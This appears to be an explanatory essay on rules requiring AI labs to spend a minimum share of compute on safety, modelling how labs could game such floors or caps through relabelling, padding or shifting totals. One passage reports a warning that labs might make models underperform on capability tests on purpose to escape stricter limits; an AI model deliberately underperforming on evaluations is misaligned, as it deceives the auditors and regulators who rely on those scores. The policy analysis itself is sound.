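# Perverse incentives in rules that set a minimum share of AI spending or compute for safety

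## What a required safety share is, and who has proposed one

A required safety share is a rule that a company developing advanced AI must devote at least a set fraction of its computing capacity, staff, research budget or revenue to safety work. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such shares since 2023, mostly asking for a quarter or a third. Related proposals limit the fraction a company may spend on making its systems more capable. Supporters like percentages because they are easy to state and the same one can apply to every competitor. The worry is that a company could reach the percentage by changing what it counts, without doing any more safety work.

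### Where a lab's compute goes

Most of the recent proposals concern compute, the processing capacity that AI companies ("labs") use to train, test and run their systems. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Capability research improves what AI systems can do, through training runs, experiments and the generation of training data. Safety research builds knowledge that should make later systems less likely to cause harm. The third use is external inference, which means running finished models for customers.

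Real accounts would need more categories than that. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of what a lab might publish. Their hypothetical lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% serves customer traffic that the lab later trains its models on, so it also contributes to capability work. Safeguard classifiers, which monitor for misuse, take 4%, and research with minimal effect on capabilities takes another 4%. The remaining 7% is idle, made up of spare chips, downtime and racks not yet switched on.

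A rule about shares has to define both the numerator, which is whatever counts towards the share, and the denominator, which is the total. In this example, different definitions give different shares even though the lab uses its compute in the same way. The share is 4% if non-capability research is divided by all compute, 8% if the classifiers also count as safety work, and about 6% if the original 4 points are divided by research compute alone. Some of those 4 points may not be safety research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers one candidate definition for rules of this kind, which lets some narrow product development count as non-capability work.

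The same ambiguity affects real figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to publish its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development compute excludes the chips that serve customers. Suppose research takes about two-thirds of all compute at Anthropic, as in Larsen and Dean's example (this is a guess for illustration). Then 6% of research compute is about 4% of total compute. A 25% minimum would require roughly four times the company's present safety work if measured against research compute, and six times if measured against total compute.

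A safety floor sets a minimum share for safety work, such as 25% of all compute, while a capability cap sets a maximum share for capability research, such as 20%. A floor doesn't directly limit capability research. Under a 25% floor, the example lab could keep all 64 points of its capability research and get the extra safety compute by turning away customers and switching on idle chips, though no lab would want to. Gan's paper is largely about whether to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research, since it has to come from one or the other and each has different drawbacks.

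A cap has the opposite gap. It forces compute out of capability research but doesn't specify where that compute goes. In Larsen and Dean's example of a lab after a 20% cap, most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises to 51% of the total. Non-capability research and classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. Even if both counted entirely as safety, their combined 22% would fall short of a 25% safety floor, although the lab fully complied with the cap.

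### A quarter of what?

Compute is only one possible denominator. The table below uses an invented lab with revenue of $20 billion a year. The lab spends $16 billion a year on compute, including $10 billion for research. It has 4,000 employees who cost $500,000 each, and half of them are researchers, so its research budget, including compute and salaries, is $11 billion.

| 25% of … | Total | What the lab owes | What the rule secures |
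|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $16 billion | $4 billion of chip time | Chips, with no guarantee of people to use them |
| Staff | 4,000 people | 1,000 people, costing $0.5 billion | People, with no guarantee of chips for their experiments |
| Research budget | $11 billion | $2.75 billion | Money that the lab can split between chips and people |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $5 billion | Money that follows sales, whatever the lab spends on research |

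The most expensive of these demands costs ten times as much as the cheapest, and their order can change from lab to lab. A young lab funded by investors might have a large research budget and hardly any revenue, so 25% of its revenue would be close to nothing.

Whether compute is the right thing to count depends on what safety research needs. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays Anthropic's caveat about its own figures, which is that the compute share doesn't directly measure total safety effort because safety research usually uses much less compute than training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). If that is right, a lab could run a serious safety programme with many people and few chips and still look negligent on a compute measure. Proponents of compute shares answer that some safety research does need a great deal of compute, whether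 for experiments done in advance or for better monitoring of models while they run. Both can be true, in which case the right percentage depends on which research the lab ought to be doing, and that is hard to write into a rule.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

In October 2023, a group of prominent academics called on companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funding on ensuring that the systems are safe and that people use them ethically, Insurance Journal reported. The group included the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Their proposal was broader than OpenAI's promise three months earlier to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured to safety work. They made it in a paper released a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Bengio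 said the matter was urgent because "AI is progressing much faster than the precautions taken." A version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

The one-third figure was a call to act, with no means of enforcement, although the same paper did ask governments to make companies legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The figure works better as a statement of priorities than as a rule. "Safety and ethical use" could cover research on losing control of AI systems, but also work on bias or content filters, which many companies would pay for anyway to keep their customers. Companies and public research funders also have very different budgets, so a one-third share would mean something quite different for each.

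The next proposal with numbers, a far more specific one, came in August 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. It responded to an open letter from that summer, in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the arrival of more capable AI. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, from a temporary halt to a legal limit on each company's monthly risk. The second option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, or else donate that 25% to outside safety nonprofits. The two minimums leave at most 5% for everything else, so together they amount to a very tight capability cap.

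The AI Futures Project reasons that if a government makes labs do less capability research, many of their chips will sit idle. Serving customers earns money, so a high inference minimum would keep the companies solvent, and the safety minimum would direct some of the remaining compute to studying the risks. The project thinks either minimum would slow progress by itself if it were high enough, but it prefers the combination as a balance of feasibility and safety. It gives 70 and 25 as examples and doesn't derive either number.

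The group also assumes that the safety compute would produce capability gains worth another 5% of compute, doubling the effective allocation to capability research. For this reason, it wants to start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that labs could spend all of it on capabilities without great harm, and to raise the minimum only once the arrangement seems to produce safety progress. It recommends a pilot at 5–20% to work out the details. The group assumes the US federal government would enforce the measures, but thinks an agreement among companies or action by states might be enough for some of them.

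The definition of safety research is deliberately left open. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety work from capability work, so it proposes making labs publish the results instead. It still isn't clear, for example, whether day-to-day monitoring of a lab's own models would count towards the 25%, or whether idle chips belong in the total.

By November 2026 the group's emphasis had moved from floors to caps. On 10 November Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that labs should first report regularly how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports, an arrangement Lifland calls verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Limits could then follow. They might be unconditional, such as a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development throughout the most dangerous period, or apply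 only when a risk assessment or capability test warrants them. A week later Larsen and Dean published the fuller version. They describe a lab under a 20% cap, but their estimate that a cap would gain about a year assumes 15%. They say they are not very confident in any given detail, which is consistent with the group's figures ranging from 10% to 20% within eight days.

These later plans set no minimum for safety. Their argument is that slowing AI development requires either cutting an input or making companies use their inputs less efficiently, and compute is an input that auditors can count. Companies could start voluntarily. Larsen and Dean hope that if one company can prove it is holding back, others will follow, and legislation might come later.

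A rule that sets a floor for safety research has to define safety research, and a rule that caps capability research has to define that instead. Larsen and Dean define capability research broadly, as anything with a positive effect on capabilities, including work that also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield would also rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They point out that the most robust definition would count everything a lab does, but they don't go that far because they want labs to have compute left over for safety. Under a cap with a broad definition, safety research that also makes models better, as much of it does, would have to compete with training runs for the same 10 or 20%.

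The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed another conditional scheme. It would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A lab that crossed one would get incentives to move compute and talent towards customers and new applications, or towards research on safety and society's resilience. In its outline of the scheme, IFP does not specify what percentage a lab should move.

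### A trigger at 205 points

The most explicit reasoning about how large the share should be comes from *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. On 19 November 2026, ptd asked labs to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with higher shares after that. The index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, combines a model's results on many tests into one score, so that people can compare models that took different tests. The post gives a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack described below.

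The 25% comes from nuclear power. Safety accounts for about 20–30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, at the low end of estimates, and ptd takes the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear disaster with the most damaging AI attack so far. Chernobyl did about $700 billion of damage. The 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd considers the most damaging AI attack, did $3–6 billion. A rise of 5 points on the index used to go with a doubling of the length of task that models can complete, and ptd assumes that it also means a doubling of danger. The damage from Chernobyl was about 155 times the $4.5 billion midpoint for the hack, which is a little more than seven doublings. At 5 points each, these add about 36 points to 169, which makes 205. Using either end of the range for the hack would change the result by only two or three points.

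The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on weak assumptions. The post itself describes the link between points and danger as heavily simplified and inaccurate. Another weakness in the nuclear comparison is that regulators require particular protections in a reactor, such as containment and backup cooling, rather than a set share of spending. The 20–30% figure is what those protections cost. It also covers protecting a finished plant, which is closer to a lab's safeguard classifiers than to its safety research.

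ptd presents the 25% as a first political step and says outright that it is not enough. The AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything at about 210 points. ptd concedes that asking for only a quarter just before that point looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that hold research compute below 20%. The proposal's appeal is that companies might agree to it, and a working precedent would make stricter rules easier later. The commitments would be voluntary, with government pressure as the fallback. The headline demand doesn't specify which work would count as safety.

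If a rule depends on a test score, a lab could manipulate the result, because it builds the model being tested. The AI Futures Project, which suggests using the same index to adjust its compute minimums, warns that companies might make their models underperform on purpose to avoid harsher limits. It thinks auditors could probably catch this, and it suggests adding private tests to make the score harder to game.

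### Has any government adopted one?

No enacted law or pending bill is known to set such a share, though the evidence is better for some places than for others. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws specifically on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties require a company to document and disclose information but don't dictate how it spends its budget.

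Three serious bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. Its outline of the bills mentions no share of compute or spending. This is good evidence that a share is not a main feature of any of the bills, but weaker evidence that none of them includes one, because an outline can omit a clause.

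People lobbying for AI regulation have mostly asked for measures other than a required safety share. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent Senate leaders a letter listing what it called its minimum requirements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations, and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place, but it did not ask for a spending share. Anthropic's chief executive does not propose one either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye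 oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five in more detail, and the closest measure to a share is a waiting period before a much stronger new model may help build its successors.

A binding federal share would probably need a new statute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that no existing law mentions compute allocation, so an agency acting today would have to stretch emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act. The comment is not a legal opinion, but the group also accepts in its post that some of its measures may require Congress to act.

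### The case for a share

Lawmakers have chosen other approaches, but some people still want a required percentage, mostly because the alternatives depend on judgement. In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. But it worries that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm it disliked, with no way for anyone to prove bias. A compute share is a cruder measure but harder to manipulate, because whether 25% of the GPU-hours went to published safety research is a question of fact. An official bribed to overlook a shortfall would therefore be easier to catch.

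A required share also scales with a company's spending, so regulators don't have to revise it as the company grows. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a regulator had set a fixed minimum equal to 25% of 2023 spending, about $108 million a year, it would now be around 0.3% of what the company spends.

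A lab that gives a quarter of its compute to safety while its rivals give nothing may fall behind, so even a well-meaning lab has reason to wait for the others. Requiring the same share of every lab would remove that reason. Amodei makes the general argument for binding rules in the same essay, where he warns that a single company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. However, the same percentage would burden some labs more than others. A lab that uses 80% of its compute for customers has only 20% left for all its research, so it couldn't meet a floor of 25% of total compute even if it did nothing but safety research. A rival with few customers could meet the same floor and still carry on with a large training run.

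The AI Futures Project itself regards a constant percentage as second best. It says that holding capability research to a fixed share gains most of the extra time early, while AI systems are still fairly weak, though that time would be more useful later. The group accepts this drawback because outsiders can check the rule.

Checking the percentage is only useful if it reflects how much safety work a lab does, and a lab under pressure can meet the requirement without doing more. Under a safety floor, it can shrink the total, for example by moving customers' work to another company. Under a capability cap, it can enlarge the total. It can also count testing and monitoring that it would have done anyway as safety research, or run safety experiments on far more chips than they need, since GPU-hours count toward the share whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

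## Theory: how a lab would respond to a required share

A small model is enough to work out which of these responses benefit a lab, and by how much. S is the compute the lab uses for safety research, K for capability research and U for serving customers, so the total is T = S + K + U. For now, U also includes idle chips. In this model the rule binds, meaning that without it the lab would do less safety research than a floor requires, or more capability research than a cap allows.

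### Floors and caps reward opposite changes to the total

Under a safety floor with required share r, the lab must keep S ≥ rT. Replacing T with S + K + U and moving the safety terms to the left gives (1 − r)S ≥ r(K + U), or

S ≥ [r / (1 − r)] × (K + U)

At r = 25% the fraction is one-third. A lab that wants three more units of compute for training or for customers must add a fourth unit for safety. In effect, the rule is a one-third tax on every other use of the lab's chips. The tax rate rises faster than the required share. It is about 5% when the share is 5%, 50% when the share is one-third, and 100% when the share is half.

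Under a required share, each unit of compute used for capability research or for customers raises the required safety compute by the same amount. A lab can lower its requirement by training fewer models, which many supporters of a floor want, or by having another company serve its customers. Suppose the required share is 25% and a lab has 100 units of compute, with 25 for safety, 45 for capability research and 30 for customers. It transfers 20 of the customer units to a cloud company, which serves the same people with the same models. If the regulator counts only the lab's own chips, the lab's total drops to 80 units and its required safety compute drops from 25 to 20. The lab can then move 5 units from safety to capability research. This cuts safety compute by a fifth without the lab lying to anyone, even though all 100 units are still running.

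A capability cap with maximum share q means K ≤ qT. The same steps give

K ≤ [q / (1 − q)] × (S + U)

At q = 20% the fraction is one-quarter, so every four units of anything else let the lab use one unit for capability research. The lab now wants a large total. Suppose it has 100 units and uses the full 20 for capability research. If it adds 25 units to the count, even idle or obsolete ones, the total becomes 125 and it may use 25 for capability research.

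| | Safety floor of 25% | Capability cap of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab must satisfy | S ≥ ⅓ (K + U) | K ≤ ¼ (S + U) |
| Change to the total that helps the lab | Smaller | Larger |
| Worked example | 20 of 100 units leave the books, and required safety compute falls from 25 to 20 | 25 idle units join the books, and permitted capability compute rises from 20 to 25 |
| How the lab would like to treat idle chips | Leave them out | Count them |
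| How it would like to treat customers served by a partner | Leave them out | Count them |

If an hour on any chip counts the same, a lab can loosen a cap cheaply by keeping a warehouse of old chips. Larsen and Dean would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip), which would make old chips much less useful for this. New chips that nobody has switched on would still count in full. In their example, idle compute is 7% of the total, and excluding it would reduce the capability research allowed under a 20% cap from 20 units to 18.6.

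A regulator who sets both a floor and a cap can make their incentives offset each other by applying both to the same total. Moving 20 units off the books would then cut the lab's required safety compute by 5 units but also cut its permitted capability research by 4. Adding 25 idle units would permit 5 more units of capability research but require about 6 more of safety compute. The lab would gain little from either move, whereas a floor or a cap alone would create no such offset.

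Genuine growth in a lab's compute also raises the amount of capability research a cap allows, though people who hear "20%" may imagine a fixed ceiling. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months. If a 20% cap cut capability research from 64 units to 20, the lab would be back at 64 units after about ten months without breaking the rule. With no cap, it would have reached about 205 units by then, so the cap still slows it a great deal.

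### A tax and a subsidy in one rule

Economists have studied this problem in fuel regulation. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) analysed a rule that limits the average carbon emitted per unit of energy in the fuel a company sells. A company can comply by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, and the cheapest plan is to do some of each. The rule therefore works as a tax on fuels dirtier than the standard and a subsidy for cleaner ones. Because ethanol also causes emissions, the emissions from the extra ethanol can in principle exceed those avoided by selling less gasoline, so that total emissions rise.

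Their method applies directly. Let λ be what a lab would pay to have its obligation under a floor reduced by one unit. Adding a unit of safety compute raises S by one and the requirement by r, so it brings the lab 1 − r closer to compliance. Adding a unit of any other compute moves the lab r further away. The floor therefore lowers the effective cost of a unit of safety compute by (1 − r)λ and raises that of other compute by rλ. If λ is $100 and the floor is 25%, safety compute effectively costs $75 less per unit and other compute $25 more. Under a 20% cap on capability research with the same λ, capability research effectively costs $80 more per unit, and everything else, including serving customers, costs $20 less.

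Safety research can also advance capabilities, much as ethanol still emits carbon. The AI Futures Project assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as 0.2 units of capability research would. Suppose a lab under a 25% floor raises its safety compute from 4 units to 25, and takes all 21 extra units from serving customers and from idle chips. Its capability research doesn't shrink, so the floor speeds up capabilities by the equivalent of 4.2 units of that research. If the 21 units come out of capability research instead, the effective total of capability research falls by about 17 units. The wording of a floor doesn't specify where the extra safety compute must come from.

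When Holland and colleagues put realistic American numbers into their model, a rise in emissions looked unlikely, so their work doesn't show that rules of this type usually backfire. A 10% cut in carbon per unit of energy reduced emissions by as much as 45% in one case. But with the 10% cut, each ton of carbon dioxide avoided cost between $307 and $2,272, while a rule that measured emissions against a fixed historical amount of energy could achieve the same reductions for $60 to $868 a ton.

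Holland and colleagues point out that their results apply to any policy that regulates a rate when the real target is an amount, such as rules for schools. If the law requires a certain percentage of pupils to pass a test, a school can comply by having fewer weak pupils sit it. They cite research finding that Florida schools reclassified more low-performing pupils as disabled, and so exempt, after the state introduced its test. In South Africa, pass rates in the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of pupils who passed fell slightly.

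Banks are a closer match, because their regulators set a minimum share. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of banks to hold core capital worth at least 9% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more) by June 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until it had covered half of that country's banking sector. Many of the chosen banks were therefore no bigger than exempt banks in other countries, so the two groups could be compared fairly. Mosk (2018), in *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, found that the banks under the rule raised their ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the exempt banks did. Capital grew by 19% in both groups. The whole difference came from risk-weighted assets, because the banks under the rule cut back their lending. Investment by firms that depended on those banks grew 6 percentage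 points less than investment by other firms.

Without the exempt banks for comparison, the 19% rise in capital would have looked like a success. A safety floor could get undeserved credit in the same way, since safety spending at a fast-growing lab may well rise with or without one. But the banks lost business by lending less, while a lab that hands customers to a partner may lose very little. A lab might therefore be even more tempted than the banks were to shrink the denominator.

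Mosk recommends requiring an absolute amount of new capital instead of a ratio, as American regulators did in their 2009 stress test. For a lab, that would mean a fixed quantity of safety compute, or a share of some past total that the lab can no longer change. As the lab grew, either requirement would become a smaller share of its current compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, 25% of last year's total is about 6% of this year's. Updating the baseline every quarter would raise that to about 18%, but a lab could then reduce next quarter's requirement by shrinking this quarter's total.

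### Relabelling: the gap depends on the definition

The model has so far taken S as given, but the lab also has some say over it. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capability research and safeguard classifiers each take 4% of compute. Assuming the research is safety research in the narrow sense, the lab falls 21 points short of a 25% floor on total compute if only the research counts, and 17 points short if the classifiers count too. If idle chips are also left out of the total, the shortfalls drop to about 19 and 15 points of the original total. For a lab that spends $16 billion a year on compute, the classifiers' 4 points come to $640 million a year.

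Whether work counts as safety is debatable for much more than the classifiers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do something unwanted and easier to sell. A lab could sincerely count all of that work as safety research. Larsen and Dean make a similar point about caps, which tempt labs to classify capability research as something else, and warn that this can happen without explicit deception.

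The European banks did something similar with capital. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied the same 2011 rule and found that banks used their freedom in calculating regulatory capital to inflate their ratios. The owners' equity in their accounts didn't rise to match, and the banks didn't become less risky. Together, the two studies show banks adjusting both the numerator and the denominator of the capital ratio.

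### Relabel, pad, or do the work

A lab that is below the required share can earn one more unit of credit in three ways, and it will tend to use the cheapest. The numbers below are invented and are all per unit of compute.

Real safety work takes a chip away from another use, which costs the lab 100 in lost value. It also needs researchers and engineers, who cost 30. If the findings are worth 10 to the lab, the net cost is 120.

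Padding means running a safety experiment on more chips than it needs. This uses up each extra chip, at a cost of 100, but requires no more people. The lab also risks a penalty if auditors object.

Relabelling is different because it doesn't change what the chip is used for. The lab pays 5 for paperwork plus the expected penalty, which is the chance that auditors reject the claim multiplied by the fine.

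| Enforcement | Relabelling | Padding | Real safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors catch 10% of relabelling and 5% of padding, and the fine is 200 | **25** | 110 | 120 |
| They catch 80% of relabelling and 5% of padding, and the fine is 200 | 165 | **110** | 120 |
| They catch 80% of relabelling and 20% of padding, and the fine is 200 | 165 | 140 | **120** |
| They catch 10% of relabelling and 5% of padding, and the fine is 1,200 | 125 | 160 | **120** |

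When audits are weak, relabelling is by far the cheapest way for the lab to meet the required share. If auditors get good at checking labels but don't check whether an experiment needed so many chips, the lab switches to padding, and the regulator's spending on better audits leads to more waste. Real safety work becomes the cheapest option once auditors can catch both relabelling and padding.

In the last row, the regulator gets the same result by raising the fine without changing the auditing. Economists have discussed this trade-off at least since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, which treats law enforcement as a use of scarce resources and doesn't assume that people will obey the law. But the table assumes that auditors never reject real safety work by mistake. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, which seems optimistic for a category this vague. With a fine of 1,200, real safety work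 then costs 180, and relabelling at 125 is the cheapest option again. With accurate audits and the smaller fine, real work costs 130 and remains the cheapest. Large fines are a poor substitute for a clear definition, because labs that do what the rule intended also risk having to pay them.

A lab would probably combine relabeling, padding and real safety work. It would first relabel the existing work that most easily passes for safety research. The supply of such work is limited, and each further claim would be less plausible, so the lab would meet the rest of the requirement with padding or real safety work.

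A minimum share can encourage a lab to pad its safety work. If an engineer finds a way to run a safety experiment on half the chips, a lab with no margin above the minimum must fill the shortfall with something else. *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion* (Laffont and Tirole, 1992) concludes that regulated firms pad less when they keep more of what they save. A lab at the minimum can't use the chips it saves on safety for other work, so it has little reason to save them. But the lab pays for its own padding, whereas customers pay for the excess under cost-plus regulation or in the Averch–Johnson model of utilities that earn a return on their capital. The lab therefore has no reason to pad beyond the required share.

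Two features of the AI Futures Project's proposal change these incentives. The first is a requirement to publish the code and results of safety research. A lab that passes off capability research as safety research then pays for all the compute but shares the benefit with every competitor, which makes relabelling much less attractive. Publication doesn't discourage padding, since a wasteful experiment is easy to publish and reveals nothing useful to competitors. It may also make real safety research less useful, because a lab will hesitate to test its newest systems if it has to reveal how they work. The project acknowledges this and would let labs withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design.

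The other feature lets the lab donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. In the table, a donation costs the lab 100, the value of the chips, and uses none of its researchers. That is cheaper than padding in every row, and unlike padding, it could lead to useful research. This works only if the nonprofits have enough skilled people to use the chips and are independent of the lab.

### A floor below what labs already spend

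If a lab already uses 8% of its compute for safety, a 5% floor has no direct effect. In the model, λ is zero, so there is no discount on safety and no surcharge on anything else. Whether a floor binds can depend on the denominator. Anthropic's safety work uses about 6% of the company's research compute but perhaps only 4% of its total compute, so it would meet a 5% floor on research compute but might miss the same floor on total compute.

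The simple model predicts that the lab at 8% stays there, because it chose 8% for its own reasons. But those reasons may not hold once the rule takes effect. Perhaps the lab spends 8% because its staff and the public expect it to be responsible, and no one knows how much is enough. Once the law requires 5%, managers who want the chips for training can argue that the lab is doing more than the government thinks necessary, and a rival that spends exactly 5% can advertise that it complies in full. Labs could then treat the minimum as a target, and the average could fall. This is a hypothesis about how people in companies use official numbers, and the model does not prove it. It is a reason to study what firms just above a minimum do after it is introduced.

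### Goodhart's law

Problems of this kind are known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the familiar wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

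The slogan runs together several different failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified. All of them could affect a safety floor:

- **Regressional.** The measure and the goal don't match perfectly, so a lab with a very high safety share is probably not quite as far ahead in safety as the number suggests.
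- **Extremal.** The relationship changes at high values. Going from 4% to 8% might fund experiments that researchers have been waiting to run, and going from 21% to 25% might not.
- **Causal.** Labs that spend more on safety today may be safer because their leaders care about it. Making another lab spend the same won't give it the same leaders.
- **Adversarial.** The lab works out what the regulator is measuring and produces that. Relabelling and padding belong here.

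The mathematics doesn't support reading Goodhart's law literally, as a reason to reject almost any numerical target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and prove that the effect of pushing the measure higher depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are common enough, doing so can become useless or harmful, which they call the weak and strong forms of the law.

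Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the goal and the discrepancy between score and goal both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more. As one selects for higher scores, the correlation between score and goal approaches zero, but the goal keeps rising. If the variance of the goal is four times that of the discrepancy and the two are unrelated, each extra point at the top of the scale adds about 0.8 points to the goal. They also construct a case with frequent huge discrepancies, in which selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal to its minimum.

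For a safety floor, the discrepancy is compute that the lab reports as safety research but uses for something else. If auditors can keep this within narrow limits, a higher reported share should still mean more safety research. If a lab can relabel nearly anything, a reported share of 60% mostly reflects its skill at relabelling. These theorems are only a rough guide, since they describe selection among random outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that the theorems don't cover adversarial players, and a lab facing a costly rule would be an adversarial player.

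### When the important part can't be measured

It is easy to count chips but hard to measure the judgement that makes safety research useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard model of this situation, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers then work harder on the basic skills tested but give less attention to curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

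In the version with two tasks, where the employer can measure one accurately and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of safety compute is worth 10 and a unit of good judgement is worth 30. If each extra unit of compute displaces 0.2 units of judgement, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4, less than half of what the compute seems to be worth. If it displaces 0.4 units, the best reward is −2, so it would be better to discourage safety compute than to reward it. But the two can also help each other, and if each extra unit of compute leads to 0.1 more units of judgement, the best reward rises to 13.

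The case for or against a floor therefore depends partly on the sign of d. Researchers who can run an experiment they have been planning will probably think harder about it, but managers who have to find a use for thousands of chips before the end of the quarter will focus on using the chips instead. Compute and judgement probably help each other at low shares and start to compete once the good experiments run out, though this is a guess.

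Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured part of the work is essential. Their example is a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor paid attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. The proof assumes that the contractor would do some careful work without a bonus. A lab that already cares about safety resembles this contractor, so a strict quota could do harm by drawing its effort away from careful safety work. A lab that doesn't care has little of that work to lose.

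Their model also provides an argument for caps. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and should restrict employees' outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure. Similarly, a regulator can limit capability research to make safety research more attractive, without having to measure safety research. However, a capped lab may simply use its chips to serve more customers. Researchers who no longer have the chips to train models can't be switched to answering customers' queries, but they could move to safety research. A cap might therefore shift more people than compute into safety.

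### Rules that rely on a stand-in

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses that name for legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the rule's purpose. A rule can be overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. A compute floor risks both, because it gives credit for padded experiments and almost none to a small team that finds a serious flaw with a few chips.

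Proxies for technology also become outdated. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could outperform most supercomputers by linking many permitted machines together, but the government kept this type of threshold until 2006.

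A percentage has the advantage that it doesn't become trivial to meet when chips improve. The categories are more likely to become outdated. If labs start continuously training models on what happens while the models serve customers, the distinction between K and U will mean little, whatever the percentage is.

The article first suggests avoiding proxies where possible, or at least using fewer of them, though it accepts that this isn't always practical or desirable. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The article also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) is more sceptical about such fixes. It argues that replacing each AI benchmark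 or test as it fails treats the failure as a local technical fault, when the cause is industry-wide competition on such numbers. By that reasoning, a better definition of safety compute would help only until labs adapted to it.

### How an imperfect floor could still work

Supporters of a floor can accept nearly all of this and still want one. They can judge the rule by how much real safety research remains after the lab has gamed it in every way available. That amount is the required share of the counted total, minus the work the lab relabels as safety and the padding it adds.

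Suppose the lab that starts with 4 units of real safety research out of 100 responds to a 25% floor about as cynically as it can. It moves 20 units of customer work to a partner, which cuts the requirement from 25 units to 20. It then counts its 4 units of classifiers as safety, relabels 5 units of capability research and pads its experiments by 3 units. It must still do 8 units of real safety research, twice as much as before. The tricks would have to fill 16 of the 20 required units before the floor added no real safety research.

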